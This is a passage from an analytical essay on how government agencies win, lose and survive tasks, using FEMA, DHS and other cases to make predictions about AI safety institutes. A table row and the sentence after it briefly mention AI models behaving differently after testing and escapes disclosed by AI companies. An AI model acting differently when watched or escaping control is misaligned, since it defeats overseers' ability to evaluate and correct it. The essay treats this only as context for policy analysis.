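These cases weaken the idea that early defects last more than the idea that rivals cause them. Change was still slow. *Spying Blind* reports that twelve studies made 340 recommendations about intelligence between 1991 and 2001, and that almost none took effect before the attacks. During the later reforms, intelligence agencies in the Pentagon defended their budgets against the new director just as they had against the CIA. Mabee, in a study of the NSC, puts more weight on shocks from outside the government. A combination of the two views seems right, in which presidents and rival agencies dominate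 in ordinary times and a disaster gives legislators a reason to join in.

*Don't Retire the National Security Act* (The American Interest, 2017) finds the case for replacing the 1947 system unclear, since much of its slowness comes from real conflicts between interests. That is a fair objection to calling the system flawed, as Zegart's title does, but it doesn't address her account of who designed it.

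### Calling something a security threat

Rivals can only argue over a new task once they have some idea of what kind of task it is. In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the best-known book of the Copenhagen School. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional meaning of security as a matter of survival, but they asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival. The issue can be military, political, economic, environmental or societal.

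They called the process securitisation. Somebody with standing, such as a minister, declares that something valued (a state, a currency, a language) faces a threat to its existence, then asks for what the book calls "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* applies that phrase to migration. The declaration is a "speech act", meaning that it does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats their comparison with making a bet or naming a ship. According to the summary of the theory in Léonard and Kaunert's *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, the issue becomes a security issue only when an audience accepts the claim.

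Suppose people in a town fall ill from the tap water. If the mayor blames an old pipe, the water company samples the supply, publishes the results and answers questions at a public meeting. If the mayor blames an attack, detectives and perhaps the intelligence services take over the samples of the same water. They have a good reason to keep the findings from the attacker, but the secrecy also keeps the findings from the chemist at the local university who might have spotted a mistake.

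Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed their theory to explain exceptional measures rather than the division of work among agencies, so using it to predict remits requires a further, fairly short inference. A government that wants to act fast and in secret already has agencies with the legal powers to do so, and giving them responsibility for the problem is easier than granting new powers to an organisation such as a water company.

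Critics have found securitisation theory loose. Stritzel (2007) says that work on securitisation had only just begun to turn the idea into a comprehensive theory of security. The role of the audience is a particular problem when a president assigns a task by order, because the audience that matters may be a few advisers whose acceptance leaves no public trace. The word "security" also doesn't always imply a claim about survival. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, which was a much milder step than declaring an emergency, though it may still have changed who expected a say in the institute's work.

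The most serious doubt is whether the description of a threat causes an agency to get the task. Intelligence agencies deal with foreign hackers mainly because foreign governments do hack, and they would probably have the task however the threat was described. An agency that wants a task will also promote the description that favours it. The theory is useful only where the facts allow more than one description, as they did with the town's water, and where the description came before the agency's bid.

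### Work that nobody can see

The way a threat is described may bring an office a task, but the office then has to show that it is doing something useful. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* sorts agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs, which are what the staff do from day to day, and outcomes, which are what changes in the world as a result.

| | Managers can see the outcome | Managers cannot see the outcome |
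|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft agency, such as a detective bureau | Coping agency, such as a diplomatic service |

People can watch an army train in peacetime, but they can't know whether the training was any good until there is a war. Wilson thought that managers in such agencies resort to checking whether staff follow procedures, because they can see whether staff do so.

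An office that exists to prevent a rare disaster is procedural at best, meaning that overseers can observe its work but can't readily judge its results. Suppose that a disaster strikes at random, on average once in 50 years, and that a good office would reduce this to once in 100 years. A useless office would go ten years without a disaster about 82 per cent of the time, and a good one about 90 per cent. A quiet decade therefore raises the odds that the office is good by only about a tenth, and raising them tenfold would take some 230 quiet years. A disaster is stronger evidence. At least one would occur in the first ten years at 18 per cent of useless offices and just under 10 per cent of good ones, so it would nearly halve the odds that the office is good.

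Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* studies politicians who must learn from rare and damaging events before making a decision that is hard to reverse, such as abolishing an agency. Waiting brings more information, but very slowly, while budget hearings come every year.

A government agency cannot point to its profit as a company can, and as Wikisum's *Wilson* notes, it may not keep its earnings for its own people. Its officials therefore look for something else to count, such as inspections, reports or arrests. Wilson compared the result with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, because work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them.

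Prevention also sets off few fire alarms. Farmers who do not get their subsidy call their senator, but people who would have died in a disaster that never happened do not know who they are. A prevention office therefore needs another client to defend its budget, usually another part of the government that uses its work.

Three AI risks are compared below by whether an established agency is already responsible for the problem, whether the office's output is easy to observe, and whether anyone would miss the work.

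| Risk | Existing owner | Observable output | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | Yes: the NSA, CISA and the FBI | Yes: counts of software flaws and repairs | Yes: network operators, software firms and the military |
| AI help with pathogens | Partly: health, defence and energy agencies each know part of the subject | Partly: testers can count the dangerous questions a model answers, but not the attacks this prevents | Partly: a small group of biodefence officials |
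| Loss of control | No | Hardly: a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards | Hardly: the developers have most use for the results, and they are also the firms under test |

These are rough judgments, and the pathogen row is the most open to dispute. A government that feared an imminent biological attack would quickly find both an owner and a client for the work. The loss-of-control row has also begun to change, because the escapes that AI companies disclosed in 2026 gave officials incidents to count, though a count of escapes does not show that an office prevented any.

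Working on hacking makes it easier for an office to defend its budget at a hearing, but doesn't give it a role that no other body has. Working on loss of control gives it such a role but makes its budget harder to defend.

### Predictions 5 to 7

The theories of founding politics and of threat descriptions add three predictions to the earlier four.

5. An office founded without a statute and with rivals at the table depends on its host. Zegart supplies the rivals, who keep the office's powers small at the start, and Moe explains why a statute would help. Without one, the host can change the office's name, leader or tasks by a decision of its own, and it is usually the only body with a reason to defend the office's budget. The prediction fails if such an office keeps its priorities through several years under a host that openly wants different ones. Help from a still more powerful patron,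 such as the president, would not refute it, because the office would merely have exchanged one form of dependence for another. The NSC, which did have a statute, still owed its recovery to presidents who found it useful.

6. Tasks with measurable output displace those without. This should happen gradually, through hiring and budgets, and it should be quickest where both kinds of task draw on the same money and staff. A separate budget line ought to slow it down. An office that keeps spending the same share of its effort on work it cannot count, while countable work is on offer, would be evidence against the prediction. If a minister simply forbids the uncountable work, that tells us nothing about it.

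7. The description of the threat decides which established agency takes it, and "security" brings in intelligence agencies and secrecy. The best test is a danger that two governments, or one government at two dates, describe differently. The prediction fails if the same kind of agency ends up with the work anyway, or if an office with "security" in its remit goes on publishing its results as before. A description that an agency promoted in order to win the task is weak support, since the agency's ambition may have done the work.

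Predictions 1 and 6 conflict on loss of control over AI. Under prediction 1, a new office would claim this risk as its niche early, because no other public body is responsible for it, but under prediction 6 the office would drop it, because work on it produces few countable results and has hardly any clients.

Which of these happens may depend on timing. A new office needs a reason to exist, and its host may not ask for figures in the first year or two. The host will ask later, and by then a few specialists in hacking may have plenty. An office that took up loss of control at the start and slowly let it dwindle would fit both predictions. An office that never worked on the subject would count against prediction 1, and one that still had a strong team on it several years later, without a protected budget or an order from above, would count against prediction 6.

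## Studies that compare many agencies

Wilson chose Hoover's refusal of drug cases to support his argument, and Ting could cite the Forest Service in reply. A fairer test checks how often the predicted behaviour occurs among agencies chosen for some other reason, such as every federal agency founded after a certain date. Researchers have done this for rivalry between agencies and for how long agencies last.

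### Police who held back and border guards who joined in

Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, have similar formal structures. The member states set up Europol by a convention signed in 1995 and Frontex by a regulation in 2004. National officials fill almost every seat on both management boards. Both agencies depend on national forces for information, and neither can compel those forces to help. But national police resisted Europol for years, while border authorities lent Frontex staff and equipment and asked for more joint operations.

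Busuioc studied Europol and Frontex because of this difference in cooperation. Her 2015 article relies mainly on earlier research to establish the difference, and on 21 interviews with senior staff of the two agencies and national officials on their boards to explain it. Up to 80 per cent of the information exchanged between countries' liaison officers reportedly bypassed Europol's formal systems. A Europol director told her that the agency's 50 terrorism experts were working below capacity. By contrast, 70 per cent of survey respondents in a 2009 evaluation of Frontex rated its risk analysis positively.

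Her explanation is that police forces want credit for solving cases, because they answer to national and local audiences who judge them by arrests and solved cases. If a detective sends Europol a list of telephone numbers and Europol breaks the case, the detective loses the credit. One interviewee said the hero is "the guy who solves the case". Some officers also feared that Europol would turn up leads in other countries and make a simple case hard to close. When they did need foreign help, they could ring someone they knew. This also modestly supports prediction 6, because cross-border work added little to arrest and solved-case figures and got little effort.

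Border authorities, by contrast, had reason to care how well their counterparts in other countries did their jobs. Most EU countries have removed the checks at their shared borders, so a person who enters Greece unnoticed may later claim asylum in Sweden. Frontex's joint operations also brought money and staff to countries that could not cope alone. The extra guards came from other national forces and the host country stayed in charge, so no rival could take the credit. One national official said Frontex was "not stealing the operation".

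Border authorities may simply have needed more help than the police did. Busuioc accepts that mutual dependence matters but argues that it works through reputation. Her best evidence is that national officials she interviewed objected to a plan, then under discussion, to give Frontex its own border guards, even though their need for help would have been the same. One expected that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". In 2019 the EU decided to give Frontex a standing corps that includes its own officers, so researchers could now check that forecast. Until someone does, the evidence for prediction 4 is good but narrow. It covers only two agencies, and its account of police motives comes largely from Europol's own staff, who had reason to blame the police.

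*Regulatory co-ordination in the EU* (2016) reports a similar split outside policing, based on interviews with British, German and EU officials. National food authorities welcomed EU coordination, which gave them more influence over lower-level authorities. Maritime safety authorities opposed it because it threatened their established position in the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body.

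Carpenter developed his theory of reputation on American agencies, and in *The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state*, Busuioc and Rimkutė (2019) ask whether it also fits Europe. They expect it to fit well, because EU agencies can rarely enforce anything and so depend on others' respect. In one of their cases, the World Health Organization's cancer agency contradicted the European Food Safety Authority, over which it had no power, on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Several national regulators later sided with the food authority, but it still faced accusations of undue influence and an investigation by the European Parliament. A technical office can therefore lose standing when it is contradicted by a body that wants none of its tasks, a danger that Wilson's rules don't cover.

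### Crowded subjects and borrowed reputations

In *Turf wars in government administration*, Finke (2020) tested whether the heads of the European Commission's departments are motivated by good policy or by turf. Heads who care about policy would cooperate efficiently on a proposal, while those who want turf would join in where their rivals do and waste effort. Finke studied all of the roughly 4,000 proposals that the Commission adopted and published between 2015 and 2017. Departments were more likely to contribute to politically prominent proposals when they expected competing departments to do so, but they left obscure technical proposals to the most specialised department. Finke concluded that competition for turf explains a significant part of the cooperation between departments.

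A proposal may be prominent because it affects many departments, in which case having many contributors could make for good policy. Contributing to a draft is also a much milder step than taking over a task. Still, the result suggests an amendment to prediction 2. Halperin expects leaders to defend what is close to their agency's essence whether or not the subject is prominent, but Finke finds that departments also respond to prominence. Other agencies may therefore leave an office's technical remit alone until its subject becomes prominent.

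Something similar may happen when an established regulator claims authority over a new technology. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, argues from the history of the FDA that a regulator is most likely to announce that existing law covers the technology when its reputation is at stake. This tends to be the case when new evidence suggests that the technology could cause serious harm, when a rival regulator tries to formalize its own authority, or when the rival fails to do so although it is officially required to.

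The FDA has both claimed and declined jurisdiction. In January 1998 it announced that it could regulate human cloning, soon after the physicist Richard Seed said he would attempt it. For decades it said it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. It reversed that position in 1996, citing new evidence about how manufacturers used nicotine, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2000. An agency can therefore leave a subject alone for years and then claim it quickly. This matters for prediction 1 because a new office's task may be unclaimed in its first year and contested in its third.

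Wilson warned agencies against joint ventures, but a junior partner may gain from them. Maor, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Balmas tested this in *The reputational dividends of collaborating with a highly reputable agency* (2023), using data on 30 federal agencies from 1980 to 2013. For each agency in each year, they counted the memorandums of understanding in force with the FDA and used a computer to score the tone of the agency's press coverage. An agency's coverage became moderately more favourable as its partnerships with the FDA increased. The gain lasted for two years after a partnership ended and was gone after four. They also tested whether good press led to more partnerships and found no sign that it did.

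This supports the half of prediction 4 that says partners gain reputation. It does not test the half about uniqueness, because an agency can have friendly press coverage and still look replaceable. Maor and colleagues also did not measure what the FDA gained. When a small office works with a famous one, the benefit to the small office probably fades soon after the partnership ends.

### How long agencies last

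Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* compared a list of agencies in the executive departments in 1923 with a similar list for 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the earlier list, 27 (15 per cent) had disappeared by 1973, an average of about one in 300 each year.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover about 6,500 agency-years, so roughly one agency in 26 ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

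Much of the gap comes from the samples. If the government founded ten offices in 1930 and closed six of them by 1950, Kaufman's two lists would show four new agencies and no deaths. The 175 agencies whose deaths he could count had all lasted until 1923, and many had already survived their early years. He also left out agencies outside the departments, which may be more likely to be closed.

Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around the organisation had disappeared. Lewis ignored name changes alone and moves of whole agencies to a new department, but he counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff carried on. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, think that Kaufman may have been somewhat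 conservative and that Lewis's criteria may have inflated the death rate.

| Study | Agencies | What counts as death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 in executive departments, alive in 1923 | The organisation's boundary disappears | 27 (15%) by 1973 |
| Lewis | 426 founded from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 251 (59%) by the end of 1997 |
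| *Political Learning from Rare Events* | 398 from Lewis's list, without temporary bodies | An official listing as terminated, plus changes of name, functions, staff and organisation | 227 (57%) by the end of 1997 |

Whether the American AI Safety Institute survived depends on the definition of agency death. When it became CAISI in June 2025, its tasks also changed, but it stayed inside NIST. It survived by Kaufman's definition, and also by Lewis's because it did not move. It would count as dead under a definition that required only a change of both name and functions.

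For an office under five years old, Lewis's rate is the better guide, because his sample includes agencies that lasted only a few years. At that rate, about a third of offices would disappear within ten years. The true share may be higher, because he left out offices too small to be listed in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, and small offices are probably easier to close.

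### Enemies, statutes and age

Lewis found that politics strongly affected which agencies died. An agency's yearly risk of dying was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created, and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action, though Kaufman had found no such difference.

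One of Lewis's cases is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the Agriculture Department. Its cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi, which touched on race, had offended Southern conservatives. The Farm Bureau, a conservative farmers' lobby, had consistently opposed the office. When Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary abolished the research office and gave its work to two other services. Prediction 3 expects agencies to shed tasks that make enemies. This case shows why an agency might want to, though it is not an example of one doing so.

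The AI Safety Institute began in 2023 under a Democratic president and without a statute, and since January 2025 Republicans have held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for those three handicaps implies nearly seven times the yearly risk of an agency with a statute, a president from its founder's party and a divided government. The institute was nonetheless still open in late 2026, perhaps because the new administration found it easier to redirect the office than to close it. Lewis's figures support the claim in prediction 5 that an office without a statute is exposed, but they do not show whether such an office takes on its host's priorities.

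An agency's age also affects its risk, and there were three theories about how. Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, thought agencies were most at risk when new, before they had won over a clientele. Moe's argument implies the opposite, that an agency is safest at its founding and becomes more exposed as its original coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected the risk to start low, rise to a peak and then fall.

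In their model, politicians judge an agency by its rare failures and acts of disobedience. In a simplified example, the average agency causes politicians 2 points of trouble a year. They score each agency by adding up the trouble it has caused so far and subtracting 2 points for every year it has existed. They abolish an agency when its score passes 10, which is 8 points for the trouble of closing it plus 2 for the value of waiting to learn more.

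An office with a scandal worth 12 in its second year scores 12 − 4 = 8 and survives. If a scandal worth 7 follows in year three, the score rises to 19 − 6 = 13 and the office does not survive. After ten quiet years an office would score −20, so only a disaster worth more than 30 would end it. A prevention office can therefore build up credit from uneventful years, but a new one has not had time to do so.

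The 398 agencies broadly fit this account, and the pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party. The timing of the peak is less certain. The risk of abolition peaks in year five on their smoothed curve, in year two or year five in a year-by-year model, and in year 12 according to their conclusion. An agency in its fifth year had about twice the odds of abolition that it had in its first, but that difference is only just statistically significant at the loosest conventional level. They also concede that Moe and Downs could both be right, because the same curve would appear if the founding coalition faded before new supporters arrived. On any of these readings, the offices that governments founded in 2023 are in or near the years when abolition is most likely.

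Agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which Carpenter and Lewis attribute to the cost of closing them. Closing an office of 30 people costs little, so a large deficit gives it little protection.

When an agency is abolished, its work usually continues elsewhere. In 1989, after many savings banks failed, Congress abolished the board that regulated them and divided its duties among three bodies. But much of the work that continued after an agency closed did so because the law still required it. United States law does not require the government to test AI models for loss of control, so a successor to CAISI could legally drop that testing. This is an inference from how these cases worked, and Carpenter and Lewis did not measure it.

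Kuipers and colleagues examined 142 independent federal agencies to see whether those that changed their basic goals survived longer. In their working paper, they found no clear effect in either direction. Pressures from the surrounding population of organisations mattered more, especially during an agency's adolescence. In their later published analysis, they concluded that agencies which changed proactively ran a higher risk of abolition. These findings weaken the argument that an office must adopt the aims of whoever holds power in order to survive. They may not carry over to CAISI or AISI, however, because independent agencies have no host department to please.

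### The scarcity of security agencies

Few of the organisations in these studies do security work. Europol and Frontex come closest, but Europol's officers cannot search premises or use force, and neither agency resembles the NSA. Lewis's list includes defence and foreign affairs agencies, but he does not report their death rate separately. A public directory may also leave out offices that a government prefers not to advertise, and a count of signed memorandums would miss secret arrangements.

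The bias probably leads these studies to understate rivalry and reorganisation among security agencies. If Zegart is right that diplomats, soldiers and spies see one another's gains as losses, rivalry among security agencies should be fiercer than among the Commission's departments. Security offices may also face more reorganisation, since Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of death more than doubled in wartime, when presidents moved functions around to mobilise.

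Prediction 7 remains untested because none of these researchers compared two descriptions of the same threat. Most of the survival figures also measure whether an office exists, not what it works on. Lewis suspected his death rate would be higher if it included agencies whose mission had changed beyond recognition. An office that kept its name, staff and building but gave up its original purpose would count as a survivor in every row of the table.

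## Histories of offices set up against rare disasters

Unlike a survival count, a history can follow one task through several reorganisations. Three American cases concern rare dangers that could kill many people: the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), an office that looked for smuggled nuclear weapons, and a series of small White House teams on pandemics. These cases are well documented partly because things went wrong, so they probably show more trouble than the average office has.

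### FEMA before 2003

President Carter created FEMA by executive order in 1979, out of more than 100 programmes from other parts of the government. Some dealt with floods and hurricanes, and others with civil defence, which meant protecting people and the government in a nuclear war. Patrick Roberts recounts in an essay for the Hoover Institution that Carter had limited authority and wanted to avoid a fight in Congress, so he moved the staff and their procedures over unchanged.

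Under President Reagan, FEMA put civil defence first. It helped to run a secret bunker for Congress under a West Virginia resort and drafted a plan to take control of the country under martial law in a crisis. The FBI and the Justice Department resented its ambitions. According to Perrow's *Using Organizations* (2005), FEMA paid for an advanced communications network that its own disaster staff could not use because it was secret. When Hurricane Andrew approached Florida in 1992, those staff bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack.

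Some members of Congress then wanted to abolish FEMA. President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt to run it in 1993, and Witt reformed it. He closed the national security division, reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff, and withdrew nearly 40 per cent of the agency's security clearances. He favoured programmes that would help in many kinds of disaster, an approach known as "all hazards". FEMA became popular, and legislators could take credit for the aid it sent. Clinton declared more disasters a year than his predecessors had, including the kind of snow emergency they had refused to fund.

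This fits Prediction 6, since relief brought visible results and grateful voters while civil defence brought neither. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, so Witt had good reason to care less about nuclear war. Terrorism is a better test, because bombers struck the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Witt at first refused to take on more responsibility for it, arguing that the threat was too unpredictable for FEMA to address well. One longtime employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others".

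### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Joseph Lieberman and other Democrats pressed for a department of homeland security. President George W. Bush opposed the idea until June 2002, when he proposed a department much larger than theirs. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November. In 2003 the department took in 22 bodies, including FEMA, the Coast Guard, the immigration and customs services and several cyber units. The White House budget office estimated that $38.28 billion moved with them, according to *Transfer of Budgetary Resources to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

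In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast asked why Bush changed his mind and why he wanted so large a department. They attributed this partly to his wish to avoid losing a big legislative battle, but put more weight on aims that had little to do with terrorism. Bush could place agencies with safety and environmental duties under a secretary whom everyone would judge on terrorism, add security work to those duties, and hold the total budget steady. The agencies would then have to cut their old work to pay for the new.

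Suppose a bureau spends $60 million of its $100 million budget on rescue and pollution control and the other $40 million on patrols. If it takes on security duties that cost $30 million, and its total budget and patrol spending stay the same, spending on rescue and pollution control falls by half, to $30 million, without any legislator voting to cut it.

*Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) gives figures that fit this account. By the department's count, the share of its resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2006, while its total budget, excluding emergency money, hardly changed. The Coast Guard spent over $250 million on environmental protection in 2001 and less than $150 million in 2005. The founding act had a section on preserving the Coast Guard's older duties, but it also gave the secretary wide power to shift resources.

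The Coast Guard, however, was already reporting a 64 per cent drop in hours spent on environmental protection while it was joining the department, so the attacks themselves must explain part of the decline. That part would probably have happened in any department. Bush's motives are harder to establish, because a president who simply feared another attack might have proposed the same department.

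### FEMA inside the department

FEMA had about 2,500 positions when it joined the Department of Homeland Security, which soon employed nearly a quarter of a million people. Bush had proposed that FEMA handle all preparation for terrorism. Congress instead gave much of it to the Office of Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. In 2003 the department's first secretary, Tom Ridge, decided to move most of FEMA's grants for states and towns to that office too. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected and lost. Ridge's aides argued that preparedness needed a law enforcement component in an age of terrorism.

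This gives prediction 7 some support. Towns needed much the same radios and evacuation plans as before, but once officials described the main danger as terrorism, an office with a police background took over helping to pay for them.

GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) records that FEMA programmes worth $998.9 million moved to the Office of Domestic Preparedness. FEMA received $513 million in public health programmes, but kept only $34 million of that after two years. The Department of Homeland Security also charged its components for shared services such as payroll, and GAO's figures for 2005 suggest that FEMA paid more than its share.

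| Part of the department | Share of staff | Share of discretionary budget | Share of the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA | 1.9% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Transportation Security Administration | 38.2% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Coast Guard | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5.5% |

FEMA's bill was $18.7 million. Several of its officials told GAO that the charges contributed to a hiring freeze, which covered more than 500 positions from September 2004 to January 2005. The department replied that the freeze was mainly meant to allow a staffing review.

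FEMA also transferred $169 million to the department in 2003 and 2004, according to Government Executive's *FEMA's Decline* (2005). A former senior official complained that the department viewed FEMA "as an organ donor", while the department's finance chief denied that these were cuts. The itemised list in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House committee that investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina, partly supports both sides. By that list, about $82 million followed work that had moved elsewhere, such as audits. Roughly $87 million went on setting up and running the department or on a shortfall at the Transportation Security Administration.

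### Hurricane Katrina and the 2006 act

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August 2005, and about 900 people died in the city. FEMA had some 500 vacancies, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. William Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, told Congress that he had once belonged to a national team of about 125 people who regularly held exercises together. Funding for such teams dried up after 2002. In June 2004, FEMA's senior disaster coordinators warned its director, Michael Brown, in writing that the teams were not ready. The House committee that investigated the response found no evidence that anyone acted on the warning.

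New Orleans asked to use a federal preparedness grant to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for rescuing people from floods. Officials turned down the request because the grant was for preparing for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 FEMA also cut off funding for an exercise that simulated a hurricane hitting the city, before the participants had settled how to run an evacuation.

It is uncertain whether terrorism took money from disaster work. Roberts finds that grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005, while Perrow writes that money for disasters shrank. GAO could not work out what had happened to FEMA's day-to-day operations because FEMA's records were too poor. Perrow doubts that a storm the size of Hurricane Katrina would have overwhelmed any version of FEMA, because so many staff stuck to inappropriate rules when they needed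 to improvise. The loss of experienced people and trained teams is much better established than the loss of money.

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 returned many preparedness functions to FEMA and forbade the secretary of homeland security to reduce the agency's capability "substantially or significantly". It also banned diverting FEMA's assets to the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department, except for temporary assignments that did not weaken the agency. Lobbying by state emergency managers helped FEMA. They had complained about the reorganisation since 2003 and had warned in writing of a failure.

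The restrictions have held up poorly. *Stretched Thin* (2026), a report by Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, says FEMA's incident teams spent 502 deployment days on missions outside the disaster law between 2014 and 2021. Starting in August 2025, the department sent FEMA staff to help with immigration enforcement. *Stretched Thin* is partisan and relies partly on anonymous witnesses, but it quotes FEMA's written statement to GAO that the duties included "operational planning support for executing arrests, raids, and patrols". The Democratic staff believe this broke the 2006 act and want Congress to add enforceable penalties. President Trump's review council instead blamed "mission creep" under President Biden, according to Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*.

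General staff cuts hurt FEMA far more than transfers to immigration enforcement did. More than 100 of its roughly 25,000 employees transferred (Legis1, *FEMA Cut Its Workforce*, 2026), while over 6,400 left between Trump taking office and May 2026 (NOTUS, *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*). The agency had no permanent administrator in Trump's second term until Cameron Hamilton took the post in August 2026 (Frank, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, 2026). Members of both parties support a bill to make FEMA independent again, and supporters testified for it in July (Newhouse, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*, 2026). Representative Delia Ramirez wants to go further and split the whole Department of Homeland Security into separate agencies (interviewed in DiMolfetta, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving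 from idea to legislation*, 2026).

FEMA's history strongly supports prediction 5. An executive order created the agency, and its priorities have changed with whoever controlled it, from civil defence under Reagan to hurricanes under Clinton and terrorism under Bush. Prediction 6 explains the Bush years less well, since results against terrorism are no easier to count than readiness for a flood. But equipment was easy to count, and in 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment and $140 million of chemical protection suits.

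### Looking for smuggled nuclear weapons

President George W. Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office within the Department of Homeland Security by directive in April 2005, and Congress authorized it by statute in 2006. Its job was to detect nuclear or radioactive material before terrorists could use it in the United States. Its budget peaked at about $500 million a year.

Other agencies already did much of this work. Customs officers ran the radiation portals, which are large detectors that lorries drive through at ports. The Energy Department had the nuclear laboratories and put detectors in foreign ports. The new office took over buying the portals and was supposed to plan a single system for all the agencies, but it had no control over the other departments' budgets.

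The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office staked much of its reputation on a new type of portal that was supposed to distinguish bomb material from harmless radiation sources such as cat litter. GAO repeatedly questioned the tests and the cost, and the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the project in 2011. GAO had also urged the office to plan better for smugglers who avoid official crossings, such as by using small boats. Prediction 6 implies this kind of neglect, because officials can report what share of containers has passed through a portal but can't count the boats that no one inspected.

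In December 2017 Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen announced a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which would also cover chemical and biological threats (Security Magazine, *DHS Establishes Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, 2017). The nuclear office's director took charge of it, according to *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Crews, 2017). A year later Congress ratified the merger in a law that abolished the nuclear office and transferred its staff, budget and functions to the new one. Although the nuclear office had its own statute, the department had already ended its separate leadership before Congress acted.

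The merged office soon ran into trouble. In 2019 the *Los Angeles Times* reported, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, that the department had dismantled or cut back several programmes for detecting terrorist threats. Leaders of the House and Senate homeland security committees demanded an explanation, according to HSToday. Gary Rasicot, a later acting head, told reporters that the office was reviving work on threats to the homeland and that he wanted to expand it (Defense Daily).

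The legal authorisation for the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office came up for renewal in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the bill. By 2025 the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The Trump administration's cost-cutting team was close to shutting it, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. In February 2026 a member of the House introduced a bill to extend the office by a year, but Congress broke it up through the department's annual spending law. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) found that the office's trainers had gone to FEMA and its radiation portals to the customs agency. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led the office, and Coyle expects this change to reduce its influence considerably. A budget file approved in June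 by the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) still contained an account named after the nuclear detection office, which Congress had abolished more than seven years earlier.

The nuclear task therefore survived in diluted form. The portals are still in place, but no senior official in the department now has preventing nuclear smuggling as a main job. Prediction 5 applies only partly, because the office had a statute for most of its existence. The department changed the office anyway, and Congress, which might have protected it, closed its successor.

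### The White House pandemic offices

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security on the National Security Council staff. No statute required it. In 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Biden restored a separate directorate in 2021.

In December 2022, Congress provided a firmer legal basis by requiring the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in 2023 and took over the duties of the White House teams on COVID-19 and mpox. Its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, also led the biodefence staff at the National Security Council (HSToday), which left less room for conflict between the two. The health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)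 kept most of the practical work, and the office's job was to coordinate them.

At its largest the office had about 20 staff, closer to CAISI's size than FEMA or the nuclear office were. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that Trump's second administration inherited six of them and that all had left by the end of June 2025. The head of the council's biosecurity directorate resigned in July. Nobody repealed the 2022 law that required the office, but the office stood empty for about a year.

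In July 2026, during a record measles outbreak in the United States and an Ebola epidemic in Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, to lead the office. It also brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, back to the National Security Council. The White House told NOTUS, for *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, that three of its councils handled preparedness together. A former official replied that Brenner could not run the office "as an army of one".

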